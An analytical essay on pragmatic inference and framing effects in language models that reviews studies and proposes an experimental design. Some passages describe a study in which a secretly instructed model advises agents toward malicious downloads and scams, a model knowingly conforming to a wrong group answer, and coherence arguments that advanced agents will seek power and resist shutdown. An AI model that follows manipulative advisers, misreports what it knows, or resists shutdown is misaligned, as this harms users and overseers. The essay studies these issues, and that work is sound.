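The Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework models a literal listener, a speaker who chooses her words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener who infers what the speaker means from her choice of words.

Let h be a possible state of the world and w a wording. The fit of w to h is 1 if w is true in h and 0 if it is false. The three agents are then:

Literal listener: L0(h | w) ∝ fit(w, h) × P(h)

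Speaker: S(w | h) ∝ L0(h | w)^α

Pragmatic listener: L1(h | w) ∝ S(w | h) × P(h)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each probability is the right-hand side for that possibility divided by the total for all possibilities. The number α measures how strongly the speaker favours the more helpful wording. When α is zero, she picks at random, and as α grows, she comes to pick the most helpful wording almost every time. Many versions also subtract a penalty for long or awkward wordings.

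*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) gives the example of a speaker who says "blue" when a blue square and a blue circle are both in view. The literal listener considers the two equally likely to be what the speaker meant. The pragmatic listener considers the square more likely, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle".

Suppose a glass is half full of water, and the listener thinks it equally likely that someone filled it to that level or drank it down from the top. "Half full" and "half empty" are both true either way, so every fit is 1. The literal listener stays at 50% whichever phrase she hears. The speaker therefore has no reason to prefer one phrase, and the pragmatic listener stays at 50% too. Penalizing the rarer phrase doesn't help, because the penalty is the same whatever happened to the glass.

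RSA in its plainest form therefore predicts no information leakage from logically equivalent frames. To get any, one has to let the fit take values between 0 and 1, so that it reflects how naturally a phrase suits a situation as well as whether it is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "half full" suits both histories perfectly (a fit of 1), while "half empty" suits a glass that was full before but only half suits one that was empty (a fit of 0.5). With α = 2, the results are:

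| Phrase | Literal listener's probability that the glass was full before | Chance that the speaker uses it if the glass was full before | Chance that she uses it if the glass was empty before | Pragmatic listener's probability that the glass was full before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "half empty" | 67% | 64% | 31% | 68% |
| "half full" | 50% | 36% | 69% | 34% |

For example, if the glass was full before, the speaker compares 0.67² = 0.44 for "half empty" with 0.50² = 0.25 for "half full", and so says "half empty" with probability 0.44/(0.44 + 0.25) = 64%. In the second row, "half full" suits both histories equally well, so the literal listener learns nothing from it. The pragmatic listener reasons that someone who had watched the glass being drained would probably have said "half empty", so she lowers her probability that the glass was full before to 34%.

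McKenzie and Nelson's participants look more like the literal listener, since only "half empty" moved them away from an even split. An even split among people doesn't mean each person was 50% sure, and changing the numbers in the model would change its results. Still, a learned link between a phrase and a situation could produce the participants' answers without any reasoning about what else the speaker might have said.

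Sher and McKenzie's argument needs only the last of the three formulas. It uses measurements of how often speakers choose each wording, like those from the dice, in place of RSA's assumption that speakers choose their words to inform.

### Guessing from clues and giving them

The broadest comparison of models with people uses Wavelength, a party game in which a speaker sees a target number on a scale between two opposites and gives a short clue, and a listener guesses the number. On a scale from "hot" (0) to "cold" (100), for example, the clue for 70 might be "early winter". *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) used 50 scales with two targets each, and collected clues and guesses from 708 people. It tested models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, along with Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

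As listeners, the largest models came close to human accuracy, and the guesses of the best model in each family usually correlated above 0.9 with people's average guesses. Small models did much worse. Adding RSA's calculations to a model's guesses did not significantly improve accuracy, possibly because models that reasoned in writing before answering often already considered what other clues the speaker could have given.

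The models' guesses also varied less than people's. Part of this difference may be an artefact, since the human guesses came from 40 people who disagree with one another, while each model is a single listener. But a listener who is too sure what a clue means will change her mind too much when she hears it, and the defence of framing effects holds only if the shift is about the right size.

The models were weaker at giving clues. In one test, human listeners tried to guess a target from clues written by Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, using four different methods. In the RSA versions, the model produced 32 candidate clues and favoured those from which a model listener was most likely to recover the target. The table gives the average distance between guess and target, so lower is better.

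| Source of the clue | Human listeners | Qwen3 32B as listener |
|---|---|---|
| Model, answering directly | 15.48 | 14.39 |
| Model, reasoning step by step | 14.23 | 12.25 |
| Model, answering directly, with RSA | 11.92 | 7.66 |
| Model, reasoning step by step, with RSA | 11.61 | 6.79 |
| Person | 8.98 | 9.85 |

The comparison favours people somewhat, because the researchers collected several human clues for each problem and kept the one that worked best. Even so, when the model did the guessing, its RSA clues worked better than people's. Human listeners did better with clues from people. The model chose its RSA clues for an imagined listener, which helps only to the extent that the real listener resembles the imagined one.

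An earlier test of models as speakers, *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, gave a less encouraging result. Each of its 2,940 games involved seven pieces of furniture that differed in size, colour, type and orientation. The researchers compared the probabilities that Llama3-8B-Instruct and RSA gave to each possible description of a target, and found a correlation of about 0.3. The rankings of the descriptions agreed better, at 0.61 or 0.74 depending on how RSA's fit was defined, but the model tended to prefer full literal descriptions to short ones that would have been enough. The test used one small model, now long out of date, and compared it with RSA rather than human speech.

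Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as speakers and listeners on the same items. The first of three tasks tested choices such as "the sun" or "a sun". "A sun" sounds wrong because a speaker who knows there is only one would say "the". As speakers, the models filled in the missing word in German sentences of this kind, and as listeners they judged whether a completed sentence was appropriate. In the second task, models either answered a question containing a false assumption or judged whether someone else's answer had accepted the assumption. The third task was a logic puzzle, which has less to do with pragmatics.

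Many models scored higher as listeners than as speakers, and models that judged an item correctly did not reliably produce the right words for it. The gap was especially wide for false assumptions, which were tested on only three older models. But listening was easier in that task because the prompt stated the false assumption, while speakers had to notice it themselves and decide to object.

For the patient's question, a model's skill as a listener matters more, so these results are mildly favourable. They also show why one kind of test is not enough, since a model that chooses words as people do may still fail to draw the right conclusion from someone else's wording.

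### When one party knows more

The doctor's choice of frame can inform the patient only because the doctor knows things about the treatment that the patient doesn't. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) studied how language models cooperate when some know things that others don't. In their simulated task, language models play three Directors, who each see one side of a structure made of large Lego blocks, and a Builder, who sees none of the sides and has to put the structure together from the Directors' instructions.

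Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers follow certain maxims. They say what is true and relevant, and they say it clearly and in the right amount. VanderHoeven and colleagues predict from this that false or irrelevant instructions should lead to moves that fail outright, whereas unclear or incomplete ones should lead to legal moves that place the wrong block. They report that the maxims did predict different kinds of failure.

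The models were first tested with no information hidden. A single Builder with all three views finished with 92% of the blocks in place when played by GPT-4.1-mini and 93% when played by GPT-5.4-mini. When the Builder had to work from Directors' instructions, the figures were 40% and 46%, even though every agent could still see all three views. Many games began with some blocks already in place, so the progress made during play was only 10 and 16 percentage points.

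The comparison exaggerates how much having to communicate hurts performance. The single Builder also received a list of three legal moves at each step, chosen with the finished structure in mind, and could do well just by picking from it. When VanderHoeven and colleagues hid the views, they prompted some Builders to take instructions at face value and others to consider whether each instruction met Grice's maxims. Prompting could improve results, but models still struggled when information was incomplete.

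All these tasks suppose that the speaker wants to be understood. Many of the people whose words reach a chatbot want something else.

### Speakers with something to gain

People respond less to a frame when it comes from a competitor, as Ghasemi and colleagues found. A reasonable model should do the same. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested models against an extension of RSA in which the speaker may care about her own interests as well as the listener's. If R_L is what the listener gains from an action and R_S is what the speaker gains, the speaker aims at a mixture of the two:

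R = λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S

The speaker's benevolence is λ, a number between 0 and 1. The listener doesn't know R_L and infers it from the recommendation, taking into account how benevolent the speaker seems and what the speaker stands to gain.

Suppose a treatment is worth either 1 or −1 to a patient, and her doctor earns a fee worth 1 to him if she accepts it. If she refuses, both get 0. If λ, the weight he puts on her outcome rather than his fee, is 0.8, recommending a bad treatment is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6 to him, so he has reason to recommend only a good one. If λ is 0.3, recommending a bad treatment is worth 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 1 = 0.4 to him. He then gains by recommending the treatment whether it is good or bad, so his patient should learn much less from the recommendation.

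The first experiment in this work compares information that a speaker means to convey with information she reveals unintentionally. Two players estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in a picture. The second player then saw either the first player's advice or, by spying, the first player's actual answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like people, changed their estimates more after spying than after receiving advice, and more when the players shared a reward than when they competed for it. But when the models reasoned step by step, they generally moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number with both kinds of information, compared with 34% for people who got advice and 37% for people who spied.

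In the second experiment, models judged a product, property or treatment that someone had recommended. The person ranged from a stranger to a lover, and stood to receive nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000 for the recommendation. The models also rated how trustworthy each person was and how tempting each payment was. Wu and colleagues put those ratings into the formulas to calculate how far each recommendation should have swayed the model. The correlation between these calculated effects and the models' actual judgments was 0.79 to 0.91 for four large models without special training in reasoning, including GPT-4o. It was about 0.7 for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, and only 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

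The third experiment used 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations for the three models tested were all below 0.2, and several were close to zero. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised most of the correlations significantly, the highest to 0.31. Wu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to the clutter in longer, more natural texts. Consistent with this, the formulas fit the models' answers better for short transcripts than for long ones.

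Two other differences between the experiments could have lowered the correlations. In the second experiment, a model judged all 16 combinations of person and payment in one conversation, which made the differences between them easy to notice, while in the third it judged each message separately. Ghasemi and colleagues similarly found that people paid more attention to a speaker's freedom to choose a frame when they met both free and restricted speakers. The YouTube channels also all had a commercial motive, so they probably varied less than a lover with nothing to gain and a stranger with $1,000 at stake, and less variation tends to weaken a correlation.

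A model that trusted salesmen far too much could still produce a high correlation if it did so consistently, because the formulas start from the model's own ratings of trust.

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5, on tasks that an agent might do for a user. The models had to find a safe download among real malicious websites, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, and choose which of four code changes would fix a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, sent them suggestions as an "external advisor". It had the right answer and secret instructions either to help or to mislead.

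Without advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it by about 41 percentage points. A model's success without advice did not predict how well it withstood malicious advice. There were only 24 tasks, so the figures for individual models are rough.

The helpful adviser did improve the models' performance, so following a stranger's advice isn't foolish in itself. But a further test makes the failures hard to excuse. Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the value of following each suggestion, from −1 to 1. On average, every model rated malicious suggestions below zero and helpful ones above. The models could tell bad advice from good when asked, but often followed bad advice anyway when they had to act. Being asked may have prompted an assessment they would not otherwise have made. Using these ratings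 to decide when to ignore the adviser brought performance under malicious advice back towards the level without advice, and kept most of the gain from good advice.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured changes of belief more directly, using the game Werewolf, in which most players are villagers, a few are secretly wolves, and everyone argues about who is who. Forty open-weight model configurations, with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), read games that other models had played. Each played the role of a villager and rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). After reading the accusation, it reported how much its view had changed, on a scale with the same range. The table shows the average shift towards suspecting the accused when the accuser was a wolf.

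| Model's earlier view of the accuser | All 40 configurations | Those with 30 billion parameters or more |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Neutral | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Distrusted | 0.14 | −0.12 |

Yang and colleagues stress that models believed trusted accusers about equally, whether the accusers were villagers (0.94) or wolves (0.96). I don't think this is a fault by itself. The model can't see who is a wolf, and if it has good grounds for trusting both accusers, it should believe both. Any fault would be in how it came to trust the wolf.

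The bottom row is more telling because an accusation from a likely wolf is, if anything, a reason to think the accused innocent. Small models still became more suspicious of the accused, while larger ones became slightly less suspicious of the accused and grew more suspicious of the accuser. The experiment included no closed models such as GPT or Claude, and it reminded each model of its earlier rating, which may have affected how much the model changed it.

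A speaker's motive can turn a favourable remark into unfavourable evidence. If a salesman offers only a weak argument for a drug, his customer may conclude that he has no better one. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) found that people reliably reacted this way only if they expected the speaker to pick the most persuasive evidence available. A model's reasonable response to "85% survive" in an advertisement could therefore be the opposite of its response to the same words from a doctor.

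### From clues to frames

No published study appears to have asked a language model what reference point a frame suggests, or to have given a model different reference points and then had it choose between two equivalent frames. Experiments on framing in models usually record only the model's final judgment. For example, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) has models rate something on a seven-point scale, with a percentage worded either positively or negatively, and counts any difference between the ratings as a sign of bias. The models in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* mostly opened the cards about worst cases and reliability, which shows what information they sought but not what they inferred from the wording.

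*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) comes closest to testing frame choice. In its task, a model learns how many stars a speaker would privately give a friend's cake, then picks what the speaker would say about it. The speaker may want to be accurate or to make the friend feel good. This tests whether the model connects words with attitudes and aims, but the options are different judgments of the cake rather than two ways of stating one fact.

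The tests that psychologists use on people would suit models too. Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, describe a 500 ml glass that started either empty or full and now holds 250 ml. A researcher could ask a model to choose between "half full" and "half empty" to describe the glass, or give the model one of those phrases and ask whether the glass started empty or full.

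Without such results, the evidence for the second premise is indirect. Success at Wavelength shows that models can work backwards from a clue to what the speaker had in mind, but "early winter" and "refrigerator" mean different things, and a model can get far by knowing how cold each is. When two frames are equivalent, a model can tell them apart only if it has learned when people use each one. Some Wavelength problems involve comparison with a typical case, since jeans are long for trousers but perhaps not for clothing in general. Even there, the model already knows how long typical trousers are and doesn't have to infer it from the wording. The choice between "the" and "a" is closer to framing, although those words differ in meaning too.

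People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, and training on human text gives some reason to expect that models have learned this pattern. If a model described glasses the same way, that would be good evidence that it had. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because later training changes how models talk and could hide what they learned about how people talk.

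A model might also infer the right reference point, and so what "15% die" suggests about a treatment, but not use that inference when it rates the treatment. Similarly, the models that Robinson and colleagues tested could rate bad advice correctly and then follow it.

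## Telling inference from bias in framing experiments on models

A model that rates a treatment lower after reading "15% die" than after reading "85% survive" may have inferred from the writer's wording that the treatment compares badly with others. It may instead have learned to give low ratings to anything near words like "die". Or it may have recognised a well-known kind of experiment and given the answer textbooks report. These three explanations predict different results when an experimenter keeps the frame and changes the situation around it.

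### What each explanation predicts

A reader can draw an inference from wording only if the wording carries information. In the invented example of patients describing a treatment, a reader's probability that the treatment was worse than the standard one differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the description used "die" or "survive". If the reader learns from the prompt that a coin toss picked the wording, that gap should fall to zero. If the reader is only 90% sure about the coin toss, a gap of about 2 points should remain.

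If the framing effect comes from word association, it should not drop when a coin toss picks the wording, because "die" is just as unpleasant a word either way. Mentioning a coin toss might even make the model more likely to recognize the question as an experiment, since experiments typically use random assignment.

If a model responds to framing because it infers a reference point from the wording, the effect should shrink when the prompt states that point, such as the standard treatment's survival rate. Some effect could remain, since the wording may still reveal what the writer thinks of the new treatment. The effect should change little if the model is reacting to the pleasant or unpleasant word itself, because that word is still in the prompt.

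Showing a model both wordings together does not clearly distinguish inference from association. Inference predicts that the framing effect will disappear, because the writer did not choose one wording over the other, but association also predicts that it will shrink, because the pleasant and unpleasant words offset each other.

A model that draws inferences from wording should respond less to a frame chosen by an opponent, or respond in the opposite direction if it expects the opponent to choose a misleading frame. Distrust of the opponent's figures could also shrink the effect, as it could with people.

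In risky-choice problems, association could explain a framing effect only indirectly, because the same kind of wording describes both options. In the gain version, the description of the sure option mentions only people saved, while that of the gamble also mentions that no one may be saved. In the loss version, the description of the sure option mentions only deaths, while that of the gamble also mentions that nobody may die. A model that reacts to good and bad phrases could therefore favour the sure option in the gain version and the gamble in the loss version.

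| Change to the prompt | Inference | Association | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the reference point | Smaller effect | Little change | Little change, or smaller if the prompt looks less familiar |
| Gives both wordings | No effect | Smaller effect | Unclear, since the pair may give the experiment away |
| Says that a coin toss picked the frame | No effect | No change | No change, or larger |
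| Makes the speaker an opponent | Smaller or reversed effect | No change | Little change, or smaller |
| States facts that settle the answer | No effect | Effect remains | No effect, unless the question is famous |
| Names the experiment | Smaller effect | No change | Effect appears or grows |

These predictions distinguish flexible inference from a fixed habit, but they don't establish whether a response is reasonable, because a fixed habit may usually lead a model in the right direction. The explanations can also be true at the same time, so an experiment may show only how much each contributes.

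### Naming the experiment

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* found that gpt-oss-120B responded to the wording only when the prompt named the experiment. This is the best evidence for recognition, since neither inference nor association predicts it.

A further result suggests that the model was acting out a role. When the prompt named the experiment and added a sentence describing the model as a sceptic who was comfortable disagreeing with others, the framing effect reversed. The model chose the sure option more often under the loss wording, by 32 percentage points in the disease problem and 46 in an invented logistics problem. One sentence about personality would not easily reverse a fixed reaction to words like "die". But a model that knew the expected result might well reverse its choices if it took the sentence as an instruction to be contrary.

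The same model behaved similarly in a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which scripted participants give an obviously wrong answer before the subject replies. It conformed in 83% of trials when the prompt named the experiment, and never when the prompt didn't. In some replies it stated the correct answer but then gave the group's answer instead. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed in either case, so naming an experiment doesn't have this effect on every model. The framing test used only gpt-oss-120B.

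Naming made little difference to anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate. The number didn't affect gpt-oss-120B's estimates when the model had learned the answer, but its estimates of invented quantities almost exactly matched the number. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* points out that repeating the number may be a rational use of the only information available. Recognition doesn't explain this pattern, which resembles how basketball fans responded less to framing when they knew more about free throws.

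The study did not test prompts that gave the problem the wrong name. If a prompt presented the disease problem as an anchoring experiment, a model that relies on the label should lose its framing effect, while a model that recognizes the problem without it might keep the effect. Also, gpt-oss-120B almost always chose the sure option in the unnamed condition, so the study could not have detected a change in how strongly the model leaned towards that option.

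### Stable choices, shifting probabilities

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) found a change of this hidden kind in Jev, a model made by TypeSafe AI. Jev returns a choice and a probability for each option, rather than text, so other software can use its output directly. It chose between a sure outcome and a gamble with the same average result, in a task taken from the original framing research and in an edited version. The researchers ran each version 500 times per frame.

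The table shows how often Jev chose the sure option and roughly how much probability it gave the gamble. The probabilities follow from the average confidence that Imperatrice and colleagues report. With two options, Jev's confidence is twice the probability of the chosen option, minus 1.

| Task and wording | Chose the sure option | Approximate probability given to the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Original, gain | 100% | 5% |
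| Original, loss | 97% | 39% |
| Edited, gain | 100% | 31% |
| Edited, loss | 100% | 21% |

Framing barely changed Jev's choices, but in the original task the loss wording raised the probability Jev gave the gamble by 34 points. A program that accepts Jev's answer only when its probability is at least 80% would accept the sure option under the gain wording and refer the case to a person under the loss wording.

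In the edited task, the loss wording lowered the gamble's probability by about 11 points. This is hard to explain by association, because a fixed reaction to loss words should push in the same direction in both versions. Recognition explains the contrast better, since Jev's choices shifted in the textbook direction only in the version closest to the textbook.

Jev showed a similar contrast on a famous probability question, which asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. It answered the original correctly in all 500 runs and an edited version wrongly in all 500. Imperatrice and colleagues caution that this does not prove memorisation. They also used only one original and one edited framing scenario, so some other difference between the two could have caused the reversal.

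Jev's probabilities measure how strongly it leaned towards each answer. Inference would require the wording to change Jev's beliefs about the options, such as how many people it expected to survive, and the probabilities can't show whether that happened.

### What the information cards left unsaid

If models are inferring information from a frame, the frame should also matter less when they have more facts. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* comes closest to testing this. Models could open information cards before choosing, and the table gives the framing effect in percentage points at each card limit, from 120 runs per frame.

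| Model | No cards | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Several of these effects are below 10 points, but only 2 of the 18 results with cards met the study's threshold, which required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie within 10 points of zero.

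Whether the remaining effects count against inference depends on what models could still have learned from the wording. In the disease scenario, the "Worst case" card for the sure option reads "400 people are not saved". A model that opened it could no longer take "200 people are saved" to mean at least 200. Models opened this card in at least 90% of runs at the three- and four-card limits. Each scenario had also already given the number of people, dollars or hectares at risk, so models had little need to infer a reference point.

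The cards did not say who had chosen the wording or which option that person preferred, so the model could still have read the wording as an implied recommendation. But the prompt mentioned no adviser and told the model that it was taking part in a decision-making study, which gave it little reason to treat the wording as advice. Inference can therefore explain a modest remaining effect, but a gap of 66 points would require a great deal of trust in an unmentioned adviser.

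GPT-4o-mini is the hardest case for the inference explanation. The "Benefits" card describes what each option saves, and the "Worst case" card describes what it loses. When limited to four cards, the model opened "Benefits" in 86% of runs and "Worst case" in 95%, so it read both wordings in at least 80% of runs. Counting paraphrased scenarios too, it gambled in 140 of 240 runs with the loss wording and in none with the gain wording. Fewer than 100 of those gambles could have come from runs where it didn't open both cards, so it gambled at least 40 times after reading both wordings.

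The framing effect grew from 36 points with two cards to 66 with four. If the model were inferring information from the wording, it is not obvious why extra facts would make the wording matter more.

The drops in the other models are not strong evidence of inference either, because most card details counted against the gamble. The no-card condition also used a simpler prompt in which the model answered immediately, and this difference in format may explain part of the drop between no cards and two cards.

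Recognition could explain some of the remaining framing effect. With cards, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o chose the sure option in at least 96% of runs in every scenario except the one that most resembles the classic disease problem. When that scenario said that 400 people would die, GPT-4.1 chose the sure option in 73% of runs and GPT-4o in 66%. The mention of deaths may have caused this drop without any recognition. GPT-4o-mini reacted most strongly to a different scenario, about a reserve fund. It chose the sure option in all 90 runs when the money was "preserved" and in 19 of 90 when it was "lost".

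### Questions with a right answer

In the risky-choice scenarios, either option can be reasonable. The numbers alone determine the answers to the comparison problems in *More or Less Wrong*, so a framing effect there is harder to defend as reasonable inference. Six models answered 300 of these problems, which compared how much two people had spent, travelled or done.

The test counted how often a model answered "less" when that was wrong. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 27% to 35% with a neutral question, depending on where the question appeared, and 83% to 92% with a question containing the word "less". Some other prompts added a possibly relevant claim, such as that one person often spends more, but a question like "Did Person A spend less?" makes no such claim.

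A limited defence is still possible, since someone who can't do the sum in her head might take the question's wording as a hint about what the asker suspects. The models did do better when they could reason in writing before answering, which brought most error rates below 30%. But the hint was uninformative here, because the same problem appeared with "less", "more" and "equal" in turn.

Part of the effect may also come from the scoring. The test expected an answer about Person B compared with Person A. In one format that asked for reasoning, models often solved the problem but used the word from the question in their answer, for example by concluding that A spent less than B when the expected answer was that B spent more. The test counted this as an error, although the two statements are logically equivalent and differ only in framing.

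*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on law, finance and medicine. In the multiple-choice part, a model chose among four answers after a question that named one of them, such as "Is this a consumer question?" With neutral questions, the models were right 55% to 62% of the time. The table gives results for four of the models when the question named an answer without arguing for it.

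| Model | Right answer named | Wrong answer named | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 28% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 34% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82% | 48% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 61% | 63% |

Naming an answer hints at what the user believes, so these questions are not strictly equivalent frames. The hint was useless in this test, because each of the four answers appeared in the questions equally often and the named answer was right a quarter of the time. Mistral 7B followed the hint and did badly, while Llama 3.1 70B mostly ignored it.

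Real users may know more. Suppose they name the right answer 70% of the time, and the models respond as they did in the test. Mistral 7B would then be right in 70% of cases (0.70 × 88% + 0.30 × 28%), compared with about 65% for Llama 3.1 70B. The two would be equally accurate if users were right about 62% of the time. Mistral 7B, which is easier to lead, would do better than Llama above that rate and worse below it, so we can't tell from the test alone which way of responding would make a model more accurate in use.

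Kim and colleagues also gave models a reason that pointed to a wrong answer, followed by a neutral question. Accuracy was between 67% and 85%, higher than with the neutral question alone. If models were weighing the user's views as evidence, a stated reason should sway them at least as much as a named answer. But the reasons may have drawn attention to useful facts in the case, so this result is hard to interpret.

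### Other reasons for an answer to change

A model may answer two frames differently simply because its answers are unstable. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by comparing reframed scenarios with plain paraphrases. Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision in 40% of cases when the new version emphasised different values, in 18% after a plain paraphrase, and in 17% when the description was more vivid.

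Some of these rewordings changed the meaning as well as the tone. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate", which makes a different claim about the post. A model that treats the two differently may just be responding to the difference in meaning. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, the size of the framing effect without cards varied even across paraphrases that kept the gain or loss wording, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model.

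In the voting game that Wang and Zhang gave to 82 models, option A is always safe, while those who choose B die if too few others join them. The models chose B in 4% of trials under one wording and 69% under the other. Because everyone in the story faces the same choice, the wording may be evidence about how others will vote. If they respond as the models did, B is fatal under the first wording and safe under the second.

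Someone who cares only about surviving can still choose A both times. But a voter who wants everyone to live has more reason to choose B if she expects most people to choose it. She would still have this reason if a coin toss had picked the wording, as long as everyone received the same wording. None of the three explanations covers this reason, so a test of inference should avoid problems where the outcome depends on how other readers respond.

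### Models that ignore the frame

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* reports that Ge and colleagues gave 20 models risky choices. They found that the reasoning models largely ignored gain and loss wording, while the conversational models responded to it.

For risky choices, ignoring the wording is probably an improvement, because no one has shown that it conveys important information there. A fair test would need a case where the wording does convey information.

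The die experiment suggests how much accuracy a listener could lose by ignoring the wording. A listener who guesses that black is the minority colour after a "black" report, and the majority colour after a "white" one, is right for 147 of the 200 imagined speakers (83 + 64), or 73.5%. A listener who ignores the wording is right half the time. If a coin toss had picked the wording, both listeners would be right half the time.

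A reasoning model might reach the same answer under both frames in at least three ways. It could convert "400 die" into "200 live" and then use only the numbers. It could identify the disease problem and draw on textbooks that call inconsistent answers a mistake. Or it could assess the wording and infer that it reveals nothing about these options. A model that used the third method might still detect when a patient's choice of words matters, but we couldn't assume this of a model that used either of the others.

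*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* reduced framing effects by putting probabilities into a standard form. This is sensible when software assembled the prompt from a database. But if a patient wrote the message, standardizing the probabilities would also remove whatever her choice between "survive" and "die" revealed.

### A test that changes how the wording came about

Ghasemi and colleagues tested for inference in people by restricting the speaker's choice of words. Leong and colleagues tested for it by passing one group's estimates to another. Both designs would work on a model, and an experimenter could combine them with 100 invented diseases so that no scenario copied a famous one.

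Each prompt would describe a new treatment with a note that says either "85% survive" or "15% die". It would add that the standard treatment is equally likely to have a survival rate of 80% or 90%. In the free condition, the prompt would say that a doctor who knows both treatments wrote the note in her own words. In the form condition, it would say that every doctor has to give the survival rate, or the death rate, on the hospital's form. A form is better than a coin toss because a coin toss may suggest an experiment. A third condition would repeat the free one and add that this is a framing experiment.

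In some sessions the model would rate the new treatment from 0 to 10. In others it would instead give the probability that the standard treatment has the 80% survival rate. The experimenter would then pass each of these probabilities to a fresh session as a background fact, alongside a note giving both figures for the new treatment, and ask for a rating. Suppose the average rating in the free condition is 2 points higher after "survive" than after "die". The explanations then predict the following differences between the frames:

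| Measure | Inference | Association | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, free condition | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points, if the model spots the design |
| Rating, form condition | Near 0 | About 2 points | About 2 points, if it still spots the design |
| Rating, experiment named | Near 0 | About 2 points | More than 2 points |
| Probability of the 80% rate, free condition | Higher after "survive" | Little difference, or a difference that remains with the form | No clear prediction |
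| Rating based on a passed-on probability | Close to 2 points | Small, unless the word also changed the probability | No clear prediction |

Mixed results would still show how much of the effect depends on the doctor's freedom to choose. If the rating gap were 2 points in the free condition and 1.2 with the form, that part would be 0.8 points, or 40% of the effect. With 400 sessions for each frame in each condition, and a standard deviation of 2 points in the ratings, the standard error of that 0.8 would be about 0.2. This assumes independent sessions, so the experimenter should spread them evenly over the 100 diseases instead of repeating a few. Plain paraphrases of each note would show how much the ratings vary with changes in wording that carry no information.

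The design can also test whether the model adjusts its estimate by the right amount. The experimenter would ask people to play the doctor, tell them the survival rates of both treatments, and count how often they write "die". If their word choices matched those of the patients in the invented example, the model's probability of the 80% rate should be 57% after "survive" and 33% after "die". A much larger gap would be an overreaction, even if it disappeared when the doctor had no choice of words.

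If the gap stayed the same with the form, the result would be harder to interpret. The model might never have considered the doctor's reasons, or it might have drawn the inference in both conditions and overlooked what the form implied. People noticed such restrictions more when they encountered free and restricted speakers together. The experimenter could therefore repeat the test with a freely worded note and a form in the same session, and see whether the model then discounts the form's wording.

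## What frame-sensitivity means for coherence arguments about AI agents

If changing a word can change which treatment a model chooses, someone might keep rewording the choice and charge the model each time it switches. Some researchers who try to predict how advanced AI agents will behave expect capable agents to avoid such losses, and argue that an agent can do this only if its preferences are consistent enough to fit a utility function.

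### From bad trades to utility functions

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a cent to get pineapple instead. She then accepts two free swaps, from pineapple to onion and from onion to mushroom. She now has the mushroom slice she was originally going to get and one cent less.

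A money pump is a series of trades like this, in which the agent finds each trade acceptable but ends up with what it had at the start and less money. Decision theorists call the diner's strategy dominated because she would have done better to refuse every offer.

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* summarises the coherence argument that AI safety researchers have built on such examples. Its premises are that an agent risks following dominated strategies unless it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, and that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies. It concludes that such agents will choose as if they were maximising expected utility. People who make the argument often add that these agents will probably pursue goals, acquire power and resources, and resist being shut down.

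An agent's choices can fit a utility function even if the agent never calculates one. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who wants only to save as many lives as possible. He may refuse to think about the price of a life. But if he funds every project that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and none that costs more than $600,000, he acts as though a life had a price between those amounts. If no single price fitted his choices, he could save more lives by moving money from one project to another.

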